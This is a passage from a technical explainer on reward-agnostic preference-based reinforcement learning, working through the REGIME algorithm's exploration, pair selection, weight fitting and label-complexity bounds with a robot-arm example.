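The third figure is larger than the fourth, even though the problem is easier. Almost all of it comes from the second term of Ridel and Cohen's bound, which makes up a smaller share of the bound as ε shrinks. An agent in that situation would do better to use the algorithm for arbitrary rewards, at least until ε falls below about 1/H, here one per cent of the largest total. The second term was far larger in earlier work. In the same example, the second term of Jin and colleagues' bound is 4 × 10¹⁵ runs, a million times the first. Their theorem established that reward-free exploration is possible with a polynomial number of runs, but it doesn't help estimate how many a real project needs.

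In *linear* environments, an agent that doesn't know the reward may need no more runs than one that does. In these environments, each state-action pair has a known vector of d features, and both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) show in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* that about $d^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$ runs are enough to prepare for every reward, again leaving out a start-up term, and that even one known reward can require $d^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$. Both bounds grow as $d^2$ because in the worst linear environment the agent has to explore every direction even if it knows the reward. This is consistent with the tabular result, since the linear class includes tabular environments, with $d = SA$, but also harder ones that the bound has to cover. The two bounds still differ by a factor of $H^3$, which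 is 125,000 for a 50-step task, so "no harder" applies only to the dependence on the number of features.

### The transition model that REGIME assumes

Zhan and colleagues don't tie REGIME to one method of exploration. Their main theorem assumes an oracle that interacts with the environment and returns estimated transition probabilities $\hat P$. With high probability, for every policy π under consideration and every step h,

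$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\big\lVert \hat P_h(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h)-P_h(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h)\big\rVert_1\Big]\le \varepsilon'.$$

The double bars denote the sum of the absolute errors over all possible next states. If the model gives the cup a 10 per cent chance of slipping and the true chance is 20 per cent, the error is 0.2, made up of 0.1 for slipping and 0.1 for holding on. The average is over the states that π visits. If a policy closes the gripper in this situation in 5 per cent of its runs, this error adds 0.01 to its average. The model can be badly wrong about states that no policy reaches, as the analysis of Jin and colleagues also allows.

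Zhan and colleagues call this requirement mild because it concerns only averages. The accuracy that the theorem demands is less mild:

$$\varepsilon'\le\frac{\varepsilon}{6BR\sqrt{H^5d\log N}}.$$

With 50 steps, 10 features, a million labels and B = R = 1, ε′ has to be about a millionth of ε. The analysis is probably pessimistic, but the formula shows that the oracle may require a great deal of uncounted interaction with the environment.

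Such an oracle exists for tabular environments, for which Zhan and colleagues cite an algorithm by Jin and colleagues. It also exists for *low-rank* environments, in which each transition probability is the inner product of two short vectors, one for the current state and action and one for the next state. The agent doesn't need to know either vector in advance. An arm with a camera might fit this description, since millions of images can correspond to a few positions of the cup. *FLAMBE* (2020) gives an efficient algorithm for learning a transition model in these environments. In other environments, REGIME's guarantee depends on finding a comparable oracle.

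### Using uncertainty as the reward

For linear environments, Zhan and colleagues replace the oracle with an explicit procedure. Treating a linear environment as a low-rank one could make the amount of data needed depend on the number of states, which may be infinite. REGIME uses the transition model only to compute φ(π), so an agent that can estimate φ(π) directly doesn't need the model.

The first subroutine, REGIME-exploration, collects the data. Before run k, it computes for each step h

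$$\Lambda_h=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}x_i x_i^{\top}, \qquad b_h(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{x^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}x}.$$

Here $x$ is the feature vector of action a in state s at step h, and $x_i$ is the feature vector that run i recorded at that step. The matrix Λ records which feature directions the earlier runs have covered. The *bonus* b is large for actions whose features point in a poorly covered direction, and the algorithm caps it at the number of steps left. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the bonus is roughly β divided by the square root of the number of visits, so after 100 visits it is about a tenth of its value after one.

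The loop then goes through these steps:

1. Set the reward for each state and action to b/H. The division keeps it between 0 and 1.
2. Start at the last step of the task and work backwards. At each step, use least squares on the earlier runs to predict the value of the next state from the current features. Add the reward, and add the bonus once more to allow for errors in the prediction.
3. In each state, choose the action with the highest resulting value.
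4. Run this policy once, store the trajectory and update Λ.

Working backwards lets the agent plan a route through familiar states to unfamiliar ones. The arm may have gripped the cup hundreds of times, so gripping earns almost no bonus. But if it has rarely been near the shelf with a cup, the bonus there raises the value of gripping, and the next policy picks up the cup and carries it over. As the shelf becomes familiar, its bonus shrinks and the arm explores elsewhere. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) had already used the bonus, divided by H, as a reward in this way.

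The second subroutine, REGIME-planning, estimates φ(π) from the stored runs. Suppose feature j is 1 when the cup is upright and 0 otherwise. Its average at step 50 under policy π is the probability that the cup is upright at the end. That is also the value of π under an invented reward that pays 1 for an upright cup at step 50 and nothing at any other time. In general, the reward for coordinate j at step h is

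$$r^{h,j}_{h'}(s,a)=\begin{cases}\phi_{h,j}(s,a)/R & \text{if } h'=h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where R, the bound on the length of the feature vectors, keeps the reward in range. REGIME-planning estimates the value of π under this reward by least squares, again working backwards, but it follows the actions of π instead of the best ones. It averages the result over a sample of starting states and multiplies by R. With 50 steps and 10 features, this takes 500 evaluations per policy, and all of them use the same recordings.

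REGIME uses the estimates of φ(π) to select pairs of policies, then runs those policies to produce the trajectories that labellers compare. The labellers never see the earlier recordings.

### What a second task can reuse

If the arm later has to pour from the cup, it can reuse its exploration runs, transition model and recorded pairs, because the cup slips with the same probability whatever the goal is. Chi and colleagues list this flexibility as a main advantage of learning a model. A change to the arm itself, such as a new gripper, alters the transition probabilities and makes the old model unreliable.

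Preference labels for one task can't simply be reused for another, because of two runs, the one that sets a cup down more gently may not be the one that pours better. Labels from closely related tasks are a partial exception, since they can provide a starting point. *UBP2* (2026) describes earlier work that trains a reward model on similar tasks and then adapts it to the new one.

A second task can reuse the same runs only if exploration is kept separate from labelling. Xu and colleagues' algorithm for settings without a simulator also explores using invented rewards for reaching a target state. But once the agent has reached that state twice and tried an action each time, the algorithm has a labeller compare the two trajectories that followed. Those trajectories depend on a policy chosen partly from earlier labels, so a second task needs new runs as well as new labels.

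Reusing unlabelled data has some practical support. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, first learn from recorded trajectories which states tend to follow which, and only then use preferences. In their experiments, this made better use of the labels than existing offline methods. However, they work from an existing dataset, so they don't test whether deliberate exploration would have produced a better one.

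### How exploration fails

Missing features are the hardest problem to notice, because the bonus measures only what the features describe. If they leave out the liquid in the cup, the bonus shrinks toward zero while the arm has hardly explored spilling. The problem shows up later, when labellers consistently prefer one of two runs with identical features, although the fitted model predicts an even split. Missing features can also make the transition estimates wrong. Engineers can check for these errors before paying for labels by running a few policies and comparing their average features with the estimated φ(π).

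States that the agent can't reach are easier to spot, since their visit counts stay near zero and their bonuses stay high. They are usually harmless. Wagenmaker and colleagues extend the reasoning of Jin and colleagues to feature directions, and double the error they tolerate each time the highest attainable probability of visiting a direction halves. This reasoning assumes that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so an injury that occurs in one run in a million counts as negligible under the theorem, although the owner of the arm would consider it serious. Problems also arise if the agent can't reach a state during exploration but encounters it after deployment, for example because every exploration run started with the cup in the same place.

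Agents can also spend most of their runs on states that nobody cares about. The recordings then show the arm probing the space under the table, and few runs involve the cup. Under the tabular bound, which grows with S², an environment with 100 states needs 25 times as much exploration as one with only the 20 states that matter. *SENIOR* (2025) steers exploration towards states that people favoured in earlier answers, but this is no longer reward-agnostic, because it needs labels while the agent is still exploring. Designers who know which states matter can exclude the rest without asking labellers anything, and a list of plausible rewards, as in Chen and Zhang's setting, could serve a similar purpose.

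Exploration can be dangerous on real hardware. The bonus sends the arm towards whatever it has tried least, which includes striking the shelf at full speed. This can lead to emergency stops and broken cups before anyone has labelled a single pair. The bounds don't account for this damage, since they count a run that wrecks the gripper the same as any other. The result stated in the title of *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) is encouraging, but someone still has to specify what counts as unsafe before the arm starts to move. That requires a judgement about good and bad behaviour, which the labels were supposed to supply.

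## Choosing the pairs to label

After estimating φ(π), the average features of each policy π, REGIME can choose all N comparisons before anyone watches a video. This relies on a strong assumption about the hidden reward.

### A reward built from known features

REGIME assumes that the hidden reward at step h is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action:

$$r_h(s,a)=\phi_h(s,a)^{\top}\theta_h .$$

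The designers supply the features $\phi_h$, and only the weights $\theta_h$ are unknown. Stacking the feature vectors of all H steps gives one long vector φ(τ) for the run, and stacking the weights gives θ. The total reward of a run is then the inner product $\langle\phi(\tau),\theta\rangle$. Averaging over runs gives the value of a policy, so two policies differ in value by

$$V^{\pi}-V^{\pi'}=\langle\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi'),\,\theta\rangle .$$

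Policies with the same average features therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are.

A task with 50 steps and 10 features has 500 unknown weights, because each step has its own 10. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* assumes the same weights at every step, which would leave only 10 in total. This assumption means fewer labels are needed, but the model can't represent a preference for gentleness only at the end of the run unless the designers add a feature for it.

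Linearity alone rules out very little, because any reward in a tabular environment is linear if each combination of state and action has its own feature. With 100 states and 4 actions, this takes 400 weights per step. The restriction comes mainly from using a small number of features.

### REGIME line by line

Zhan and colleagues define the algorithm as follows:

1. Start the *design matrix* at $\Sigma_1=\lambda I$, where I is the identity matrix and λ a positive number.
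2. Explore the environment without rewards and learn a transition model, which gives an estimate $\hat\phi(\pi)$ for every policy.
3. Find the two policies whose average features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered:

$$(\pi^{n,0},\pi^{n,1})=\arg\max_{\pi^0,\pi^1}\big\lVert\hat\phi(\pi^0)-\hat\phi(\pi^1)\big\rVert_{\Sigma_n^{-1}},\qquad \lVert x\rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}}=\sqrt{x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x}.$$

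4. Add this pair to the design matrix. With $x_n$ as the difference between the two feature vectors, $\Sigma_{n+1}=\Sigma_n+x_nx_n^{\top}$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are N pairs of policies.
6. Run both policies of each pair in the real environment and record one trajectory from each.
7. Have people label all N pairs of trajectories.
8. Estimate θ by maximum likelihood.
9. Return the policy with the highest estimated value $\langle\hat\phi(\pi),\hat\theta\rangle$.

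Steps 3 to 5 run entirely in the learned model, so engineers could print the complete list of pairs before the arm moves again. Step 3 searches over every pair of policies, which is very hard to compute for all but small problems.

### An example with three policies

Suppose a run has just two features, progress towards the shelf and gentleness. Policy A moves fast and has φ(A) = (2, 0). Policy B is gentle but makes no progress, so φ(B) = (0, 1). Policy C does nothing, and φ(C) = (0, 0). With λ = 1, the squared norms develop like this:

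| | A−B | A−C | B−C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| After choosing A−B | 0.83 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| After also choosing A−C | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

At the start the design matrix is the identity, so the squared norm is the ordinary squared length. A−B is (2, −1), with squared length 5, and REGIME picks it first. The matrix and its inverse become

$$\Sigma_2=\begin{pmatrix}5&-2\\-2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_2^{-1}=\frac{1}{6}\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

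For A−C, which is (2, 0), the squared norm is now 4 × 2/6 = 1.33, the largest of the three.

A−C comes next because labels on A−B aren't enough to determine both weights. If progress is worth 1 and gentleness 2, policies A and B both have a value of 2, and doubling the weights gives both a value of 4. Labellers would be evenly split between A and B in either case, but A beats C by 2 with the original weights and by 4 with the doubled ones.

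After two choices, A−B and B−C tie. If the loop continues, each of the three comparisons gets about a third of the selections. The pair REGIME chooses also increases the determinant of the design matrix the most, so the method is a step-by-step version of D-optimal design from statistics.

The squared norm would be the remaining variance in the estimated difference between the two policies if each label directly measured the reward difference with a noise variance of 1, and if λ expressed a prior belief that the weights are small. A real label is less precise because it only indicates which run is better.

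The theorem about REGIME doesn't cover λ = 1 in this example. It requires λ ≥ 4HR², where R bounds the length of the feature vector at one step. The difference between two stacked feature vectors has length at most $2R\sqrt{H}$, so this condition keeps every squared norm at or below 1 from the start. With H = 1 and R = 2, λ must be at least 16. At λ = 16, the squared norms begin at 0.31, 0.25 and 0.06, and REGIME chooses A−B four times before A−C ties with it. With a budget of four labels, REGIME would therefore compare only A and B, which doesn't separate the two weights.

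### Why planning needs no labels

Suppose the transition model is exact. Let π* be the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one that REGIME returns. Since $\hat\pi$ looks at least as good as π* under the estimated weights, the value lost by choosing it is at most

$$\langle\phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\hat\pi),\,\theta-\hat\theta\rangle\;\le\;\lVert\phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\hat\pi)\rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}}\cdot\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert_{\Sigma}.$$

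The first factor on the right depends only on features. π* and $\hat\pi$ are unknown during planning, but the norm for this pair can't exceed the largest norm over all pairs of policies. REGIME reduces that maximum by repeatedly choosing the pair that attains it. The labels affect only the second factor, the error in the weights, which Zhan and colleagues bound separately.

The same list of pairs therefore works for someone who wants speed and for someone who wants gentleness. But REGIME also uses labels to distinguish policies that one of them would reject at once. An algorithm that chose pairs after receiving a few answers could skip those comparisons.

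*CRED* (2026) assumes that the reward is linear in trajectory features. It keeps a probability distribution over the feature weights, updates it after each label, and next picks the pair whose label is expected to give the most information about the weights.

### When the best pairs depend on the answers

REGIME counts every label with the same feature difference as equally informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model this is only an approximation. For a general reward function $r_\theta$, the information in one label about the parameters θ is

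$$\sigma'\big(r_\theta(\tau^1)-r_\theta(\tau^0)\big)\;g\,g^{\top},\qquad g=\nabla_\theta r_\theta(\tau^1)-\nabla_\theta r_\theta(\tau^0).$$

The vector g describes how the reward difference responds to small changes in the parameters. For a linear reward, g is the feature difference and doesn't depend on θ. The slope σ′ still depends on θ because it varies with the difference between the two rewards. REGIME leaves the slope out of its design matrix, and its analysis uses κ to account for the smallest possible slope.

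If the true weights in the three-policy example are (2, 1), the values of A, B and C are 4, 1 and 0. The slope is 0.197 for B−C, 0.045 for A−B and 0.018 for A−C, since nearly everyone prefers A to C. The best plan by the determinant criterion puts half the labels on A−B, half on B−C and none on A−C. With weights of (0.5, 4), the values are 1, 4 and 0, and the best plan leaves out B−C instead. The designers would therefore need a rough idea of the weights before they could know which comparison to drop.

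Giving each comparison a third of the labels is a reasonable compromise here. It needs about 23 per cent more labels than the best plan in either case. The loss from an equal split can be larger when there are more options. *The semi-algebraic geometry of optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe, 2019) studies four options as the differences between them grow along one line of parameter values. When all four are equally good, the best plan uses all six pairs equally often. As the differences grow, it drops one pair, then a second, then a third. In the limit, the equal split needs twice as many labels as the best plan.

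They also prove that whenever the best plan uses as few pairs as possible, its pairs form a chain linking all the options, and each pair gets the same number of labels. With m options, the chain uses m − 1 of the m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs. Dividing labels equally among all pairs can therefore require up to m/2 times as many labels when the rewards are far apart, or 5.5 times as many for eleven options.

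Kahle and colleagues suggest running a small screening experiment to estimate the parameters roughly before choosing the main plan. This would probably reduce the number of labels needed for the robot arm too, but the main batch would no longer be strictly reward-agnostic.

Another solution is to average over what the labeller might want. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2025) plans comparisons between images before collecting any answers, so that an image generator can learn a user's taste. Its information matrix also depends on unknown weights, through the probability that the user picks each image. The paper replaces this probability with its average under a prior that favours no particular taste, which gives 1/K for each of K images. For two images and a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the average is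 exactly one half, and the matrix for a pair becomes a quarter of $xx^{\top}$, where x is the difference between the images' features. The method therefore ranks pairs by the same kind of quantity as REGIME.

Averaging the probability can make answers look less predictable than they are. Suppose a user is equally likely to be someone who picks the first image 99 per cent of the time or someone who picks it 1 per cent of the time. The average probability is one half, which suggests information of 1/4 per label, but the true figure for both kinds of user is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. The approximation is most misleading for pairs with the largest feature differences, which are the pairs this kind of plan favours. Schacht and colleagues describe an adaptive variant that collects a batch of answers, estimates the weights and uses the estimated probabilities to plan the next batch.

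Computation is another reason to leave out the slope. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a design matrix of plain feature differences because each new pair then requires only a simple update of the matrix and its inverse. If the matrix included the slopes, all of it would have to be recomputed whenever the reward estimate changed. Including the slopes can give a tighter bound on the error in the weights, but κ reappears in later steps of the known regret proofs.

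A nonlinear reward causes a more serious problem. Suppose labellers don't mind how fast the cup moves as long as it stays below some speed limit. If the only feature is average speed, a steady run and a run that alternates between stopping and exceeding the limit can have identical features. REGIME gives this comparison a norm of zero and never selects it, although labellers would have a clear preference. If the designers know the limit, they can make the reward linear again by adding a feature that counts the steps above it.

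No such fix is available if the limit is unknown, because even without the slope σ′, the best pairs then depend on the limit itself, which the labels are meant to reveal. For example, comparing a steady run at 20 centimetres per second with one at 30 is informative if the limit lies between the two speeds, but almost worthless if the limit is 50.

Designers can approximate an unknown limit with several features, one for each range of speeds, but this adds more weights. Because the reward may not be linear in a neural network's inputs, *Reviving The Classics* (2025), on reward models for language models, instead assumes that it is linear in an intermediate representation inside the network. The usual design formulas then apply to the weights of the last layer. But if the network has to learn that representation from preferences, planning depends on labels again.

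### Planned averages and recorded runs

REGIME plans with the average features of each policy, but labellers watch single runs. If policy A drops the cup in 10 per cent of its runs and policy B never does, the average difference in a "dropped" feature is 0.1. In the plan, this pair of policies therefore adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the corresponding entry of the design matrix. In the recordings, the difference is 1 in a tenth of the pairs of runs and 0 in the others, so the average contribution is 0.1, ten times the planned value.

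In general, the average of $xx^{\top}$ over recorded pairs equals the outer product of the average difference plus the covariance of the differences. So on average, the recordings cover every direction at least as well as the plan does. But with only 20 pairs, there is a 12 per cent chance that none includes a drop.

Zhan and colleagues use three design matrices in their proof. The first uses average features in the learned model, the second uses the true averages, and the third uses the recorded trajectories. Maximum likelihood guarantees accurate weights in the directions covered by the third matrix, but a policy's value depends on the true averages. A concentration argument shows that, with high probability, the squared error measured with the true averages is at most twice the squared error measured with the recorded trajectories, plus a term that grows only logarithmically with N. The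 accuracy required of the transition model keeps the first matrix close to the second.

Planning with averages can also miss useful comparisons. Two runs of the same policy may differ a great deal, but REGIME would never choose to compare them because the difference in their average features is zero. The matrix of Schacht and colleagues is built from how often each policy visits each state, and it accounts for variation within a policy.

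*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids the mismatch by choosing among already recorded trajectory pairs, using their actual features. Its method may request several labels for one pair and none for another, and it stops early once the determinant of the design matrix reaches the value it would have if every pair had one label. A REGIME project could borrow this step. For example, the arm could run each planned policy five times, and the engineers could then use the recordings' features to pick the most informative ones. This would remain reward-agnostic and wouldn't bias the fitted weights, because the selection doesn't depend on anyone's answers.

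### Fitting the weights

Once the labels are in, REGIME fits the weights by maximum likelihood. If $x_n$ is the feature difference between the preferred run and the other run of pair n, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_{\theta}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(\langle\theta,x_n\rangle\big).$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, without a constant term. Any local maximum of the function is also a global maximum, so standard software can find the best weights efficiently.

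Suppose each of the example's policies, A, B and C, produces its own run every time, without variation. Labellers prefer A to C in 8 of 10 comparisons, so the weight on progress, θ₁, should satisfy σ(2θ₁) = 0.8, which gives θ₁ = 0.69. If they prefer B to C in 6 of 10, the weight on gentleness is 0.41. These weights imply that A should beat B about 73 per cent of the time. Labels on A−B can test this prediction, and if the results differ from it only by chance, maximum likelihood finds the weights that best fit all three comparisons.

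If all ten labellers preferred A to C, the likelihood would keep rising as θ₁ grew, so θ₁ would have no finite estimate. REGIME prevents this by limiting the length of each step's weight vector to B and the total reward of a run to $r_{\max}$. Schacht and colleagues instead subtract a penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, from the log-likelihood. With either method, unanimous labels show only that the difference is large, and the limit or penalty the designers chose mostly determines its estimated size.

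### Settings and checks

The choice of features matters most because no number of labels can make up for a missing one, although each added feature brings more unknown weights. Units also matter because the starting matrix λI treats all features alike. If the designers record speed in millimetres per second instead of metres per second, its values become a thousand times larger, and REGIME's early choices will focus on speed. The effect fades as the plan gets longer, but it is simpler to rescale the features to similar ranges beforehand.

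For a 50-step task with R = 1, the theorem requires λ to be at least 200. In a small batch, a value this large can make the plan repeat the same few comparisons many times, as in the three-policy example. Engineers can compute the plan for several values of λ and compare the coverage without using any labels. Schacht and colleagues varied their regularisation from 0.1 to 100 in their experiments.

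The batch size can also be chosen partly in advance. In a well-balanced plan, the largest squared norm is roughly the number of unknown weights divided by the number of pairs, or about 0.1 with 500 weights and 5,000 pairs. A Bradley-Terry label carries at most a quarter of the information of a direct measurement with unit variance, so the least certain difference between two policies would have a standard error of at least 0.6. If that error is too large for the task, the project needs more labels or fewer features. The alternative is to label in several batches. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* starts a new batch whenever the determinant of the design matrix has grown by a fixed factor, so the number of batches grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

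Before paying for labels, engineers should calculate the smallest eigenvalue of the design matrix from the recorded trajectories. If it is close to λ, the recordings contain almost no information about some combination of weights. After the first choice in the example, the smallest eigenvalue equals λ, which is 1. Its direction is (1, 2), in which A and B can't be told apart. After the second choice, the smallest eigenvalue rises to 1.47.

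A small eigenvalue is sometimes harmless. If every run starts with the same cup in the same place, features of the starting position never differ, so they can't affect the choice between policies. A small eigenvalue is a problem when the arm will later work under other conditions. Suppose the shelf is always at the same height during exploration, so a fast movement is always a high one. No choice of policies can then separate the weight on speed from the weight on height, and the engineers have to move the shelf. *CRED* makes such changes part of the method by choosing parameters of the environment along with the trajectories.

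After labelling, the main check is how well the reward model predicts labels it wasn't fitted to. Schacht and colleagues set aside 60 choices among four images for each test. A reward model trained on their planned comparisons predicted about 60 per cent of these choices, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Accuracy stayed near that level with as few as 10 training episodes, while random exploration did worse with less data. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, made the choices in place of people, so human choices could be harder to predict.

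Accuracy alone is hard to judge because even the true weights can't perfectly predict a noisy labeller's choices. If all pairs differ by 1 in hidden reward, the best possible accuracy is 73 per cent. A more useful check is to group the held-out pairs by predicted probability and compare the predictions with the labels. Among pairs for which the model predicts 73 per cent, the favoured run should win about 73 per cent of the time. This check can also be done separately for fast and slow runs. If the predicted probabilities are right for slow runs but too high for fast ones, the reward probably isn't linear in speed.

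## How many labels are saved

Zhan and colleagues prove that REGIME returns an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ under three conditions:

$$\lambda\ge 4HR^2,\qquad N\ge\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\lambda\,\kappa^2B^2R^2H^4d^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right),\qquad \varepsilon'\le\frac{\varepsilon}{6BR\sqrt{H^5d\,\log N}} .$$

N is the number of labels, H the number of steps in a run and d the number of features per step. R and B are the maximum lengths of the feature vector and the weight vector at one step. κ is larger when the most lopsided comparison gives less information, and ε′ is the error allowed in the transition model.

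The label bound grows with λ, so the smallest permitted value, 4HR², is the best choice. The bound then becomes $4\kappa^2B^2R^4H^5d^2/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving ε or doubling the number of features quadruples it. Doubling the length of the task multiplies it by 32, or by more if longer runs also widen the range of rewards, which raises κ.

The label bound doesn't include the number of states, actions or candidate policies. A robot arm with a camera that captures millions of different images can need no more labels than an arm with a hundred states, if the same d features describe what people care about in both cases.

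### Why more labels reduce the loss

The proof starts from the bound used in planning, under which the value lost is at most the norm of the feature difference between REGIME's policy and the best policy, times the error in the fitted weights.

The norm shrinks because the planner runs out of directions that it hasn't covered. Adding a pair with squared norm $u_n$ multiplies the determinant of the design matrix by $1+u_n$. Feature differences have bounded length, so N pairs can multiply the determinant by at most $(1+N/Hd)^{Hd}$, which would require them to spread evenly over all Hd directions. This limits how many pairs can have large norms:

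$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}u_n\le 2Hd\,\log\!\Big(1+\frac{N}{Hd}\Big).$$

This is the elliptical potential lemma. REGIME always chooses the pair with the largest norm, and norms can only shrink as the matrix grows, so after N choices the squared norm for any two policies is at most the average of the $u_n$, which is at most $\tfrac{2Hd}{N}\log(1+\tfrac{N}{Hd})$. With 50 weights and 5,000 pairs, this bound is about 0.09.

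For the fitted weights, Zhan and colleagues use a known result about maximum likelihood. Measured with the design matrix of the recorded runs, the squared error is at most a constant times

$$\kappa^2\big(Hd+\log(1/\delta)\big)+\lambda HB^2 .$$

The first term comes from noise in the labels and grows with κ and the number of weights. The second term comes from the starting matrix λI, which adds λ times the ordinary squared error. Because the weights have bounded length, that error is at most about HB².

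Because labellers see single runs instead of averages, the proof also adds a term of order $H^3dR^2B^2\log(N/\delta)$ to the squared error. This term would be unnecessary if repeated runs of the same policy were always identical.

Up to logarithmic factors, the error in the weights therefore stays constant as N grows, while the norm falls as $1/\sqrt N$. Their product also falls as $1/\sqrt N$, so the number of labels must grow as 1/ε².

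An imperfect transition model adds errors that more labels can't remove. If the model's error is ε′ per step, its predicted distribution of states can be off by hε′ at step h. Over a whole run, this changes a policy's estimated value by about BRH²ε′. The model's error also distorts the design matrix, which adds a term of order $\sqrt N\,BRH^2\varepsilon'$ to the error in the weights. The norm contributes a factor of about $\sqrt{Hd/N}$, so the $\sqrt N$ factors cancel, leaving a loss of order $BR\sqrt{H^5d}\;\varepsilon'$ regardless of the number of labels. The third condition keeps this loss small.

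### Compared with labelling every pair of runs

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, analyse an online algorithm that collects runs and labels together. In each round, it does the following:

1. Fit the reward weights to all labels so far.
2. Discard every policy that some other policy beats by more than the remaining uncertainty.
3. From the policies that are left, choose the pair with the largest uncertainty about its difference.
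4. Run both policies once, get a label, and update the reward estimate and the transition model.

REGIME uses a similar norm to choose pairs, but it has to search among all policies because it has no labels to rule any out.

When the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, the regret after T rounds is at most

$$\tilde O\big(\kappa d\sqrt T+H|S|\sqrt{|A|dTH}+H^{3/2}\sqrt{|S||A|dTH}\big),$$

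where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Regret of $C\sqrt T$ means an average loss of $C/\sqrt T$ per round, so about C²/ε² rounds are enough to bring the average loss down to ε. Zhan and colleagues use this relationship to compare the two methods, leaving out H, B, R and logarithms:

| | Pairs of runs | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Online algorithm | $(\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert d+\kappa^2d^2)/\varepsilon^2$ | $(\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert d+\kappa^2d^2)/\varepsilon^2$ |
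| REGIME | $(\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert d+\kappa^2d^2)/\varepsilon^2$ | $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ |

The term with |S| is the cost of learning how the environment responds, and κ²d² is the cost of learning what people want. The online algorithm asks for a label on every pair, even if it needs the runs mainly to improve its transition model. REGIME doesn't reduce the number of runs, but it leaves the exploration runs unlabelled. Its label bound is lower by a factor of

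$$1+\frac{|S|^2|A|}{\kappa^2 d}.$$

This factor can be enormous or close to one:

| Environment | κ | Online labels × ε² | REGIME labels × ε² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 states, 10 actions, d = 20 | 5.1 | 200 million | 10,300 | 19,000 |
| The same | 150 | 209 million | 9 million | 23 |
| The same | 22,000 | 194 billion | 194 billion | 1.001 |
| 100 states, 4 actions, d = 400 | 5.1 | 20 million | 4.1 million | 4.9 |
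| The same | 150 | 3.6 billion | 3.6 billion | 1.004 |

In the last two rows, every combination of state and action has its own feature, so d = |S||A| and the ratio simplifies to 1 + |S|/κ², which doesn't depend on the number of actions. Each state then adds weights that the algorithm has to learn from people's labels, so the number of labels depends on the number of states.

The savings are large only when there are many states, few features and a small κ. If κ is large, learning the reward takes so many labels that labelling the exploration runs as well would add little to the total. The comparison leaves out constants and powers of H, and their effect is much larger than a saving of 0.4 per cent.

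The 19,000-fold figure depends on which bound from *Dueling RL* is used. The bound in the abstract omits the factor |A| that the theorem has on the |S|² term. With the abstract's bound, the ratio in the first row would be about 1,900.

### A smaller bound is not a smaller need

All of these figures are upper bounds on the number of labels needed, and the online algorithm might need far fewer than its bound. Pacchiano and colleagues leave the fundamental limits of the problem to future work.

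A lower bound on runs can show how much of the difference is certain. According to Chi and colleagues, even an agent that knows the reward needs on the order of |S||A|H³/ε² runs in the worst case, so a method that labels every pair of runs needs about that many labels. In the first row of the table, |S||A| is 10,000, almost the same as REGIME's 10,300, so none of the 19,000-fold saving is certain if H is ignored on both sides. With a thousand times as many states and the same 20 features, REGIME's bound would not change, and the certain saving would be roughly a thousandfold.

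The bounds also suggest that the saving comes from learning the transition probabilities without labels, rather than from choosing every pair in advance. When Pacchiano and colleagues give their algorithm the transition probabilities, |S| and |A| disappear from its regret bound, and the number of labels falls to about κ²d²/ε². An agent that explored without labels first and then chose its comparisons one at a time, using each answer to plan the next, would probably have much the same label bound as REGIME.

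The online algorithm in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) requests a label only when its prediction of which trajectory people would prefer is sufficiently uncertain.

The two algorithms also solve different problems. Pacchiano and colleagues want the agent to perform well while it is learning, whereas REGIME can run bad policies as long as the final one is good. REGIME's reward also has to be a sum over steps, while Pacchiano and colleagues allow features of a whole trajectory that aren't sums, such as whether the arm ever touched the shelf. With such features, the best policy may depend on everything that has happened so far.

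### Linear environments

For linear environments, Zhan and colleagues prove that the label bound stays the same and that the number of exploration runs has to be at least

$$K\ge\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^9B^2R^4d^5\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

The *covering number* $\mathcal N$ of the policy class is the smallest number of policies such that every policy in the class is close to one of them. It appears because the agent has to estimate the average features of all policies from the same recordings. If we again leave out $H$, $B$ and $R$, REGIME needs $(d^5\log\mathcal N+\kappa^2d^2)/\varepsilon^2$ trajectory pairs in total and $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels.

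If the policy class is too large, $\log\mathcal N$ can make the run bound useless. Zhan and colleagues therefore suggest *log-linear* policies, which choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. For this class, $\log\mathcal N$ is at most Hd times a logarithmic factor, so the number of runs grows roughly as d⁶. If the class allows large enough weights, its best policy is within ε of the best policy of any kind, and the policy REGIME returns is within 2ε of that optimum. Neither the label bound nor the run bound depends on the number of states.

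The bound on the number of runs is still far too large to use for planning. For a task with 10 steps and 5 features, B = R = 1 and ε = 0.1, it is about 3 × 10¹⁴ runs before including $\log\mathcal N$.

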